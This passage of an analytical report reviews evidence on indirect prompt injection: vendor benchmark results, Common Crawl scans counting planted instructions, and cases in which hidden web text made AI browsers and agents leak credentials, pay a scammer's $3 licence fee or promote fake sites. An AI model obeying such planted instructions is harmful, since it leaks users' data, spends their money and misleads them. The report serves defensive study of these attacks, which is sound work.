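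An attack counts as successful if the agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making a payment the user didn't intend. For Fable 5.1, the estimated success rate was 0.1% within one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Most of the successes came when the agent operated a computer through its screen. The rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for that kind of task, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for using other tools.

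Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several of the models in the competitions. They are stronger than a typical entry, but the set is fixed, so a model released later faces attacks that nobody wrote for it. Anthropic acknowledges that models that were targets in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because participants often tailored their attacks to them, so it reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison between those models fairer, but their low rates are partly due to participants not having tailored attacks to them.

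OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on this benchmark, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards, whereas Anthropic had switched off its protections against injection, though not its general classifiers. The difference between OpenAI's 8.5% and Anthropic's 1.0% is hard to interpret without knowing how much each company's safeguards contributed.

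### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's tests use GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used tests to be told apart.

GPT-Red succeeded much more often with planted instructions than with direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. These are percentages of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed against people using the product.

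With GPT-6 Astra, the indirect rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% per query. If attempts were independent, this would reduce the chance of success within 15 attempts from about 44% to 3%, or by a factor of 14. That is still a much bigger improvement than on the Gray Swan benchmark, where the rate fell by a factor of about three.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI also uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in training. Astra was trained to resist that kind of attack, and some of what it learnt may apply mainly to GPT-Red's attacks. People in a competition attack in other ways, so the threefold improvement against their attacks is probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker, although the two tests also differ in their safeguards and tasks.

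### Google's approach

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google trains and tests defences for the Gemini features in Gmail, Docs and its other office software. The company collects attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting them, and public disclosures. It generates variations of these attacks, uses some to train its defences and keeps others for testing. To measure an improvement, it runs simulated attacks on the software with and without the new defence.

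Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no rates. Keeping some variations for testing is good practice, but it mainly shows whether a defence copes with new versions of attacks Google already knows about. New kinds of attack would be a harder test, which is presumably one reason Google keeps looking for them. Gavish writes that indirect injection is not a problem a company can solve once and then stop working on.

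According to Anthropic's system card, attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic doesn't know whether the public version that Gray Swan tested had extra safeguards.

### Unwanted actions and forced answers

These tests mostly count unwanted actions. The Gray Swan benchmark tests for harmful actions such as data theft and unauthorised payments, and Google's framework tests for leaks of sensitive information about the user. A chatbot that recommended the wrong camera because of a planted sentence would pass both. In the browser test, a program checked whether each injection had worked, but Anthropic doesn't separate altered answers from unwanted actions, though it says every success was in a low-severity scenario.

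OpenAI used to publish results for a test called "Search and Function-Calling", which, judging by its name, was closer to web search. It dropped the test from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had saturated it. That is mildly reassuring about simple injections in search results, but a saturated test can't show how a model would respond to a stronger attacker.

The rate for forced answers may well be higher, just as Llama 4 Scout altered summaries more readily than it leaked a secret. Safeguards may also do less to prevent them. One of auto mode's two layers checks incoming text, and the other checks outgoing actions. If a planted sentence only changes what the chatbot tells the user, there may be no suspicious action for the second layer to block. We therefore can't assume that the browser test's result of zero would hold for a chatbot that answers questions, even with the same pages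 and attacker.

The filter for incoming text would still apply. In the coding tests with the stronger Shade, it cut successful attempts by more than three quarters on Fable 5.1, but by only about a fifth on Sonnet 5 with reasoning (from 19.47% to 15.76%). It is unclear how well the filter would catch a sentence that asks for a favourable mention of a product, because such a sentence can look much like ordinary advertising.

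### The trend since 2025

Models have clearly improved when compared on the same test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's early work. According to SecurityWeek, an automated attacker in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The attacker discarded failed attempts and built on promising ones, and it needed no knowledge of how the models worked.

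Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, against an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to be effective. After Anthropic improved the safeguards, the attack success rate was 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk and an unsolved problem. In the later browser test with safeguards off, the rate was 6.04% for Fable 5 and 2.64% for Fable 5.1.

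Attackers have also improved. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. By September, the stronger Shade succeeded in all 40 of its coding scenarios against the newer Opus 5. The scenarios may differ, so these results don't show that the newer model is weaker, but they do show that a reassuring result can go out of date within months.

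Even results for the same model can change from one system card to the next. When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder wrote that the attack success rate was zero across 129 scenarios in the browser test and 2.0% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported a Gray Swan rate of 4.8% for Opus 5. By then the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the tests included the handover to older models. In the browser test, which now had 110 scenarios and used attacks developed against Opus 4.7, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven scenarios with safeguards off and in none with auto mode on.

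## Counts of injected instructions on the public web

Researchers search stored copies of the web for instructions addressed to AI systems. These searches show what people have actually published, while tests with a persistent attacker estimate what someone could do to a model. Most of these researchers use Common Crawl, a free archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages.

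### From a matching phrase to a confirmed injection

Billions of pages are too many to read, so a count starts with a list of phrases that are common in injections, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions. Khodayari and Acharya, who drew on this collection for their tests of 13 models, took phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations. They swapped in alternative verbs and nouns, producing 3,963 phrases. Aho–Corasick, a standard algorithm, searches each page for all of them in a single pass.

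A match shows only that the phrase is on the page. Pages that explain prompt injection are likely to quote examples, and Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that a simple search mostly turned up harmless material, much of it research papers, educational posts and security articles. Google therefore had its Gemini model judge the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged to the surrounding document, and people then reviewed the results.

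Khodayari and Acharya relied on human reviewers to classify matches. They mention that a planted instruction could in principle mislead a model doing the classifying. They kept 1,000 characters of context for each match, then grouped matches with the same wording and position so that reviewers could judge each group at once. Reviewers counted a match if the text worked as an instruction to a machine, but not if it quoted or described one.

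Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 (43%) were confirmed as injected instructions. That is a higher share than Google's account would suggest, but the researchers automatically accepted every match in the HTTP headers sent with a page, where an article about prompt injection would not normally quote its examples. At least 5,408 of the confirmed instructions were in headers, and no more than 30% of the remaining matches were confirmed.

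trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out that the largest group therefore got the lightest checking. The shortcut is reasonable, though a security test or a copied server configuration could also put such a phrase in a header.

### One page in 124,000

Khodayari and Acharya processed about half of the October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). The 12,075 confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

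The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet addresses directly and can find servers that no web page links to. These searches brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger collection is useful for studying the content of the instructions, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the researchers retrieved only records that matched a phrase. According to trackr.live, dividing all 2,042 hosts by the number of hosts in Common Crawl would inflate the share of affected hosts about sevenfold.

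About half of those 2,042 hosts may be a single case. The same template, which tells the model to return a fixed phrase indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, and 1,017 hosts sent a header called X-LLM. The counts are so close that the two groups are probably the same servers, perhaps running the same software.

The chance that a chatbot will read an injection differs from the share of pages that contain one, which is one in 124,000. If a search system picked five pages at random for each question, about one question in 25,000 would bring in an affected page. But search systems prefer pages that rank well, and Khodayari and Acharya found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites than among those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Nearly half of the Common Crawl injections were also in headers, which a system that passes on only a page's text would drop. Both facts suggest that the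 average user's risk is lower than one in 25,000 questions, though it could be far higher for a user who asks about a product that an attacker is promoting.

### Site owners and copied text

Site operators were responsible for 9,731 of the 12,075 injections in Common Crawl, or 80.6%. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Piet and colleagues trust site owners and treat reviewers, sellers and advertisers as possible attackers, so their threat model would exclude about four fifths of these injections.

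The label "site operator" means only that the text was in a part of the page that the operator controls. As trackr.live notes, a plugin, an advertising script or an intruder could have put it there.

The number of people involved is much smaller than the number of injections. The operators' 9,731 instructions came from only 179 hosts, an average of 54 each, because one server setting can add the same header to every page. Khodayari and Acharya therefore prefer to count hosts when the operator placed the text. On a job board, where each advertisement may have a different author, they find the page count more informative.

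Replacing details such as numbers with placeholders and grouping similar wording reduced the 15,387 injections to 363 templates. Of these, 54 covered 95% of all injections and 144 appeared only once. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, a request for a story about a given topic, appeared 1,463 times on only two hosts.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint sees shared templates as a sign of "organized tooling". Forcepoint and Google published their findings in the same week in April 2026, and neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Site owners who copy a joke or a protest from one another would produce the same pattern, so shared templates alone don't show that anyone is organising the injections.

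### Motives

Two researchers sorted the combined collection of 15,387 injections by apparent purpose. One instruction can have several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 | Print random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse personal details |
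| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 | Put a telltale phrase in a job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 | Praise a product or cite this page |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Khodayari and Acharya class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. The categories contain 1,864 and 1,795 of the 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 hosts must be in both. One published example contains a request for random numbers, followed by terms for anyone who trains AI on the site. Its author looks more like a publisher angry about scraping than someone trying to deceive a chatbot's users, although a user who asked for a summary could still get nonsense.

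The attempts at reputation manipulation are the closest to a forced answer. They include 1,040 requests to promote a product or content, 502 demands for a positive review and 48 attempts to favour a job candidate. Another 542 are attempts to make the model cite a particular source. Apparently all but one of these came from a single site, which had instructions on 540 of its pages for models to trust no other source on the subject. That site accounts for more than a third of the category.

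Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data targeted the system prompt, and four targeted secrets such as access keys. One writer wanted the model to email a limerick about cheese along with its prompt data.

### How long the instructions stay up

The researchers estimated the age of the injections by looking up earlier copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among the pages with an archived copy, 93.1% already contained an injection three months before the October 2025 crawl, 77.3% six months before and 65.8% a year before.

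This method favours long-lived text because it starts with pages that had an injection in October 2025 and misses any injections published and removed before then. Injections looked less stable in a later check. When the researchers opened pages in January 2026 to see whether visitors could see the planted text, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements (34%) were gone. Some had been in job listings that had closed or forms that had changed. The January check left out headers, which may last longer because nobody has a reason to edit them, so the two results can both be right.

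### Google's scan

Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots for injected instructions and published its results on 23 April 2026. It sorted the instructions it found into pranks, helpful guidance, search engine optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious instructions. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes a prank that told AI assistants to tweet like a baby bird, and companies that told assistants to call them the best in their business.

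The helpful guidance came from site owners who wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context, such as a reminder to check the facts. One of the deterrents sent AI readers to a second page that never finished loading.

Google divides the malicious instructions into theft and destruction. It found only a small number of attempts at theft. These were cruder than the attacks in published research, and the example Google shows was a site author's experiment. Several sites contained instructions for AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thinks these are unlikely to work. Overall, Google found mostly individual authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and no significant number of advanced attacks.

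The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. The rise is a reason to repeat the scan, but it is weak evidence of a trend, partly because Google doesn't give the number it started from. A 32% rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance, but one from 2,500 to 3,300 would be hard to explain that way. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, which can differ by as much as a billion pages.

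### Unit 42's telemetry

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached a more alarming conclusion in March 2026, writing that indirect prompt injection "is being actively weaponized" on the web. It relied on telemetry, the data from the company's own monitoring, and described 12 cases in detail.

Unit 42 rates each injection by what its author wanted and how much harm it would do if it worked:

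| Severity | Meaning | Examples | Closest category in Google's scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wastes effort or spoils output without lasting harm | A recipe inserted into an answer; harmless measures against scraping | Pranks; deterring AI agents |
| Medium | Biases a decision that doesn't directly involve money | Favouring a job applicant; forcing positive reviews | Search engine optimisation, for reviews |
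| High | Aims at financial gain or helps a scam succeed | Recommending a phishing site; making an unauthorised payment | Search engine optimisation, for phishing sites; none for payments |
| Critical | Targets infrastructure or confidential data | Deleting a database; leaking the system prompt | Malicious |

The last column is a comparison of the two descriptions, since neither company classified the other's data.

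Requests for irrelevant output were the largest group in Unit 42's data, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2%. Attempts to get past an AI content moderator came third, at 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in the chart. The chart's segments add up to 95.5% with the lower figure and 99.5% with the higher one, so 9.5% is probably correct. Unit 42 gives no totals, so these percentages can't be converted into numbers of pages.

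Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks and lists several of its products in the report, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. That motive doesn't make the 12 cases less real, but it is a reason to want the missing totals. Google also has mixed incentives, because it sells both security services and AI models that read the web.

### "Actively weaponized" and "limited sophistication"

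These two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A few attackers with criminal aims are enough to justify the first, and the second describes their skill, so Google could call their pages unsophisticated without contradicting the first. Unit 42's cases of criminal intent include a fake betting site whose footer presented it as the only trusted one, pages that tried to make an agent send $5,000 or buy running shoes, and a scam advertisement aimed at an AI reviewer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler also found sites seeking cryptocurrency payments.

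The reports differ in tone partly because they use different definitions. Unit 42 assigns severity without considering how likely an instruction is to work, so it rates a single hidden line telling an AI to delete its database as critical. Google also classes similar commands as malicious, but describes most of their authors as pranksters or experimenters. Both Unit 42 and Khodayari and Acharya collected a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates it as low severity, a category it describes as playful, protective or non-malicious in intent, while Khodayari and Acharya class it as disruption, which they treat as an offensive purpose.

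Sampling seems to account for more of the disagreement. If the groups had looked at similar pages, they should have found roughly similar rates for features that don't depend on judging a motive, such as visibility. But Unit 42 reports that 37.8% of its injections were in visible text, while Khodayari and Acharya could confirm that only 1.5% of theirs were visible to visitors. Their total includes thousands of injections in headers, but even among those still present in ordinary page elements, only 8% were visible.

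The shares for destructive commands also differ widely. Unit 42's share is 14.2%, compared with 1.0% for command injection in the academic study, or at most 2.7% if requests for the model to modify or delete itself are included. Broader definitions could narrow this gap but are unlikely to close it. Unit 42 says the attacks it analysed came from malicious websites, and a security company has good reason to focus on suspicious sites, while Common Crawl collects pages whether or not they look dangerous.

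The Common Crawl counts are therefore better evidence of how common injections are on ordinary pages. Unit 42's cases are more useful for showing that people with something to gain have started trying them. Neither can show how often a model obeyed, because the researchers collected the pages but not chatbots' responses to them.

### Later counts

More recent scans cover particular places where site owners write to AI systems. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) searched the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 crawl. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header aimed at AI, most used it to point to another resource. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

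Khodayari and Acharya found header injections on at most 179 hosts in Common Crawl, after searching more than five times as many URLs. A site that sends the same header with every page will turn up even in a small sample, so the number of sites found isn't proportional to the number of pages searched. The methods also differed, so the two figures don't show whether the practice has grown.

Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which some sites provide to guide language models to their main pages. It found prompt injections in "a few" of them. Signals Corps counted two injection attempts in such files from 113,457 sites. An instruction planted in one of these files may also have almost no readers. In a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs that Common Crawl cites, 97% of the files had received no requests.

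### What the scans miss

All the Common Crawl counts leave out pages behind a login and most social media. Google said in April that it was keeping social media for a separate study. Common Crawl also skips sites that refuse crawlers. Publishers who object strongly to AI companies may be especially likely to refuse, so the counts could miss some sites that carry protective instructions.

The choice of search phrases also affects which kinds of injection a study finds. Khodayari and Acharya report that 99% of the injections they found try to replace the model's task, and suggest that defenders should concentrate on that pattern first. But many of their search phrases were commands of this kind, so the search was bound to find such injections. It could miss a sentence that a seller had refined by testing several versions on a chatbot, or the blogger's polite request to mention a harbour walk.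 As trackr.live observes, a search for familiar phrases is biased toward amateurs, which also makes the attackers in these studies look less skilled than they may be.

Khodayari and Acharya say they may have missed instructions in other languages, disguised wording and text inside images, and they call their result a lower bound for explicit text instructions. A search of stored pages can also miss text that a script adds after the page loads. No search for instructions can count planted falsehoods, because a page that gives the wrong Sunday hours for a museum looks like any other page about a museum.

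A site can also show AI readers a different page from the one it shows other visitors. If Common Crawl's crawler gets the ordinary version, the injection never enters the archive. Andrews found 139 sites with a header recording whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. These sites can evidently tell the two kinds of visitor apart, but the header doesn't show whether they serve them different text. To find out, a researcher would have to request the same page as an ordinary browser and as an AI agent, then compare the results.

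## Reports from products in use

Scans of stored web pages show what text people have planted, but not how chatbots responded to it. Reports about particular products can establish up to four things: somebody planted the text, a product read it, the text changed the product's output, and somebody was harmed. Each needs its own evidence. A saved copy of the page is enough for the first, but the third requires some idea of what the product would have answered without the planted text, and the fourth requires finding someone who was harmed.

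### Hidden text on a product page

In December 2024, the *Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search feature, which was then available only to paying customers. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the newspaper built a fake product review page and asked ChatGPT about a camera on it. ChatGPT's answers matched the fake reviews. The *Guardian* also tried a page with negative reviews and a hidden instruction to rate the product only positively, and ChatGPT followed the instruction.

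The visible reviews were negative, so the hidden instruction is by far the most likely cause of the praise, and the test reaches the third step. It is weaker evidence about retrieval, because the *Guardian* asked ChatGPT about sites the newspaper had made, much as the Bing Chat demonstrations of 2023 began with the page already open. If someone simply asks for a good camera, ChatGPT might never retrieve that page.

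An instruction may not have been necessary. The Star (2025) reports the newspaper's warning that a large amount of hidden text about a product's benefits could also affect the answer. Such planted content would be ordinary promotion, except that the shopper can't see it.

Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation* overstates the test's novelty by calling it the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool. Nestaas and colleagues had published similar results for Bing Copilot and Perplexity earlier in the year. OpenAI did not comment on the specific case. Jacob Larsen, a security researcher whom the *Guardian* consulted, saw a great risk that people would build sites purely to manipulate chatbots, but he thought OpenAI could solve part of the problem.

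The one suggestion of real harm comes from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, where *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* (2024) mentions code that led to a financial scam. The monitor labels its summary as AI-generated, and heise online's account of the test includes no such loss, so the entry is at best a lead to follow up.

OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's models several times since then, but the weakness remained after at least one of those changes. The security company Tenable found seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including new indirect injections, and its report *HackedGPT* states that they were still present with GPT-5.

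### A false article with no instructions

Early in 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain changed chatbots' answers without giving them any instructions. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had invented. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

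The BBC test used a planted falsehood, not an injection. It covered retrieval as well as the model's response, because the products found the article themselves when someone asked about the subject. But Germain had chosen an easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data shows practically no searches for it, so one page can easily dominate. Futurism notes that the models' training data did not contain the answer either, so the chatbots had to rely on what they found online.

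Chen, Hong and colleagues found that AI search products blocked nearly all old-fashioned search spam. Germain may have succeeded where the spammers failed because Germain had no competitors, while they were targeting queries that other sites also wanted to rank for. The experiments on search by embeddings are consistent with this explanation, since planted text did worst on questions that many genuine pages answered well.

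Germain had also published an article about invented traffic police who were good with hula hoops. During an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the presenter searched Google for the subject, and the AI Overview described the invented officers. This was an informal repetition, but someone other than Germain carried it out.

In the other attempt, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put her at the top of the hot-dog ranking, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He suspects that his claim had gained support by then because several blog posts had repeated it, as had his BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, exposing a planted falsehood can help keep it in chatbots' answers, but nobody has tested that explanation.

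Germain's commercial examples matter more than the hot dog example because people with something to gain wrote the pages that real products used to answer questions. He found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study published by a company, and financial advice drawn from sponsored articles. He also cites research in which ChatGPT, asked for the best product of some kind, relied in about 44% of cases on a list in which a company ranked itself first. Some of those recommendations may still be right, since a company that ranks itself first may deserve it.

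Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. He advises people to check the original source for product recommendations, recent news and facts about local businesses, and to worry less about common knowledge that many pages confirm.

### Pages planted by scammers

Criminals who plant pages containing injected instructions have a clear motive, but it is usually unclear what effect the pages have. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI system checking the advertisement to approve it, claiming that a compliance team had already done so. The page contained 24 separate attempts to inject such instructions.

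The injection targeted an advertising platform's automated reviewer, but the people who lost money would have been shoppers who saw the advertisement afterwards. Unit 42's heading for the case refers to the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but the company acknowledges in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use. The case therefore establishes only that somebody planted the injection. Even proof that people had bought the glasses wouldn't show that the injection worked, because shoppers could fall for the discount on a page that no AI had reviewed.

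Zscaler, another security company, reported two campaigns in July 2026 and gave more evidence for them. One used a site that posed as documentation for a software library and was optimised to rank highly in searches for that library. Hidden text told AI agents working on a coding problem that they had to buy a $3 licence key to clear an error. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site.

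SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* quotes Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, who suspects the attacker kept the price low on purpose. A payment of $1 to $5 would probably fall within an agent's spending limit and would be unlikely to set off a fraud alert.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these do not prove that the page had victims. The payments were larger than the amount requested on the page, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the exact amount would not show that an agent had made it, because the site also offered the same fake key to human developers.

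Zscaler tested the page on an agent it built with a browser and a payment tool, in a closed environment with no real money. The agent made the payment with four of the 26 language models tested: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models from 2024. Zscaler set no spending limit so that it could measure the greatest possible exposure, but a $10 limit would not have blocked the $3 payment.

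Zscaler describes this as "measurable real-world impact", but only the page came from the real world. Zscaler built the agent, and its instructions let the agent decide which tools to use. The figure of four out of 26 also counts models, and few people may use many of them for such work, so it isn't the probability that a typical agent would pay.

The other campaign, which is closer to a forced answer, used a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for language models to treat its fake address as the authoritative one and rank it first. A user who asked a chatbot where to log in to DeBank could then end up on the scammer's page.

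Zscaler gave the same 26 models the contents of several pages and asked which addresses they could trust. Every model rejected the fake DeBank site when the real one was among the pages. When the real site was absent, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied.

This test may understate the danger in one respect, because asking a model to judge whether a site is trustworthy warns it that the site may be fake, while a simple request for the login page does not. But an ordinary search for DeBank would probably also return the real site, and none of the models made the mistake when the real site was present. The hidden text may not have caused the two errors. Zscaler reports no run with the same fake page without its hidden instructions, and a convincing imitation alone might have fooled the two models.

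The OECD's monitor also has an entry on these campaigns, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), which describes them as "resulting in financial losses", again in text labelled as AI-generated. Zscaler's report, the entry's source, documents no such losses, so a count of victims based on the monitor would include some that the source doesn't support.

### From a wrong answer to an unwanted action

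In an AI browser, a language model can read pages, click and type, often while the user is logged in to email or a bank. A sentence planted in a web page can therefore make the browser send something or change an account, whereas in a chatbot it could only spoil a summary.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which the security company LayerX built a page that presented the task to AI browsers as a game where the usual rules did not apply. All six products tested, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension, then copied login credentials from the user's GitHub account and sent them to the attacker. None flagged this as a breach of its rules. The "credentials" were a harmless file, so the test shows that real products took an unwanted action, but not that it caused harm.

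LayerX had reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas. Anthropic attempted a fix that, according to LayerX, did not work, and Perplexity closed the report without acting on it. The makers of the other three browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, never replied. LayerX recommends that browsers ask the user before an agent reads from a logged-in account.

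A University of Washington study examines why an injection in an AI browser can do so much damage. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing the content of another, even when one page embeds the other. This lets people open a dubious site next to their bank's. An AI agent that reads both sites and can carry text from one to the other can defeat the policy.

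Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). In four of them (Atlas in its "agent mode", Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet), the agent read content embedded from another site. Using their own test pages, they demonstrated a theft on Atlas in which the agent copied content from one site and submitted it to the other.

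A malicious page could steal content from a site embedded in it, and an embedded page could steal content from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider the second attack more worrying, because sites that hold secrets usually block other sites from embedding them, whereas many ordinary pages embed advertisements from other companies.

They found no working injection for the other three browsers, though they weren't trying to write a sophisticated one. In a basic test, the user told the agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas in agent mode obeyed, and the other three refused. The user's instruction gave the page some authority, which makes Atlas's obedience less damning and the other agents' refusals more impressive. This doesn't affect the finding that in these four browsers only the agent's resistance to injection keeps one site's content from another.

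OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, and Anthropic did not reply. The paper also lists Perplexity as not having replied, but according to a later University of Washington press release, Perplexity declined the report.

Firefox AI Mode, the least risky browser in the study, could also do the least. It sent the model a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarise it, left out embedded content, and could not act on the page. Claude for Chrome was at the other extreme and could run code inside web pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner single it out in their advice to users, although they had no working injection for it.

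The researchers also found that some of the browsers mixed content from earlier pages into later answers. When asked which animals a fictional woman called Alice liked, Comet gave a list drawn from past conversations and several test pages. The researchers imagine a user who visits a phishing page with a false telephone number for their bank. The agent might recognise the page as fake at the time but still supply the number weeks later, after losing track of its source. This could happen even if the page contained no instructions.

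*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* used only simple page instructions. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) adds an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrites the planted text over several rounds to make the agent carry data between sites.

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. At least one of the attacks involved no planted web page, although Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents all four as examples of a single flaw. Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, because Anthropic's extension did not check that a click came from the user. An attacker would first have to get a malicious extension onto the user's computer, which is much harder than publishing a web page. Even a model that resisted every injection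 would not have prevented this attack, because the flaw was in the extension's ordinary software.

### Missing failures and uncertain fixes

| Case | Who planted the text | Furthest step established |
|---|---|---|
| Camera reviews, 2024 | Newspaper | Answer changed on a page the testers supplied |
| Hot-dog ranking, 2026 | Reporter | Answer changed after an ordinary question |
| Advertisement for glasses, 2025 | Scammer | Text planted |
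| Fake software documentation, 2026 | Scammer | Text planted; four models paid in a test |
| Fake DeBank site, 2026 | Scammer | Text planted; two models misjudged it in a test |
| Credential game, 2026 | Security company | Unwanted action in six products |
| Seven-browser study, 2026 | Academics | Unwanted action in one product |

Reporters or researchers had planted the text in the cases where a real product gave a different answer or took an unwanted action. Scammers have also planted such text, but nobody has shown that a product in use followed it. Germain's commercial examples come closest to showing this, but they involve self-promotion and false content rather than instructions to a model.

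None of these cases has a documented victim. That is only weak evidence that there were no victims, especially where the attack changes a chatbot's answer. Someone who buys the second-best camera on a chatbot's advice has no reason to suspect that a hidden sentence on a web page influenced it, so they have nothing to report. A fraudulent payment leaves a record, though many people would overlook a $3 charge.

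The cases can't be turned into a success rate either, because failed attempts are rarely published. A team that succeeded with only one page out of 50 could publish the same report as a team that succeeded with its first page. Notopoulos's failed article is an exception, and it became known mainly because she was trying to outdo a famous success. The companies that run the products are better placed to measure the rate, since they could search their logs for answers based on pages with known injections, then run the same questions again with the injected text removed.

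It is also hard to know whether a company's fix has blocked a whole type of attack or only the published example. According to eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI*, LayerX made its disclosure to OpenAI on 30 October 2025. About three months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner got Atlas to leak data by a different route. Atlas may have changed since those tests, so they can't show whether the current version is vulnerable.

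In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft through several AI browsers and urged developers to extend the same-origin policy to AI agents. Its report, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), omits the products' names because the companies had declined to take part in a coordinated disclosure, so users can't tell whether the report covers the browser they use.

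## Tests of defences against a forced answer

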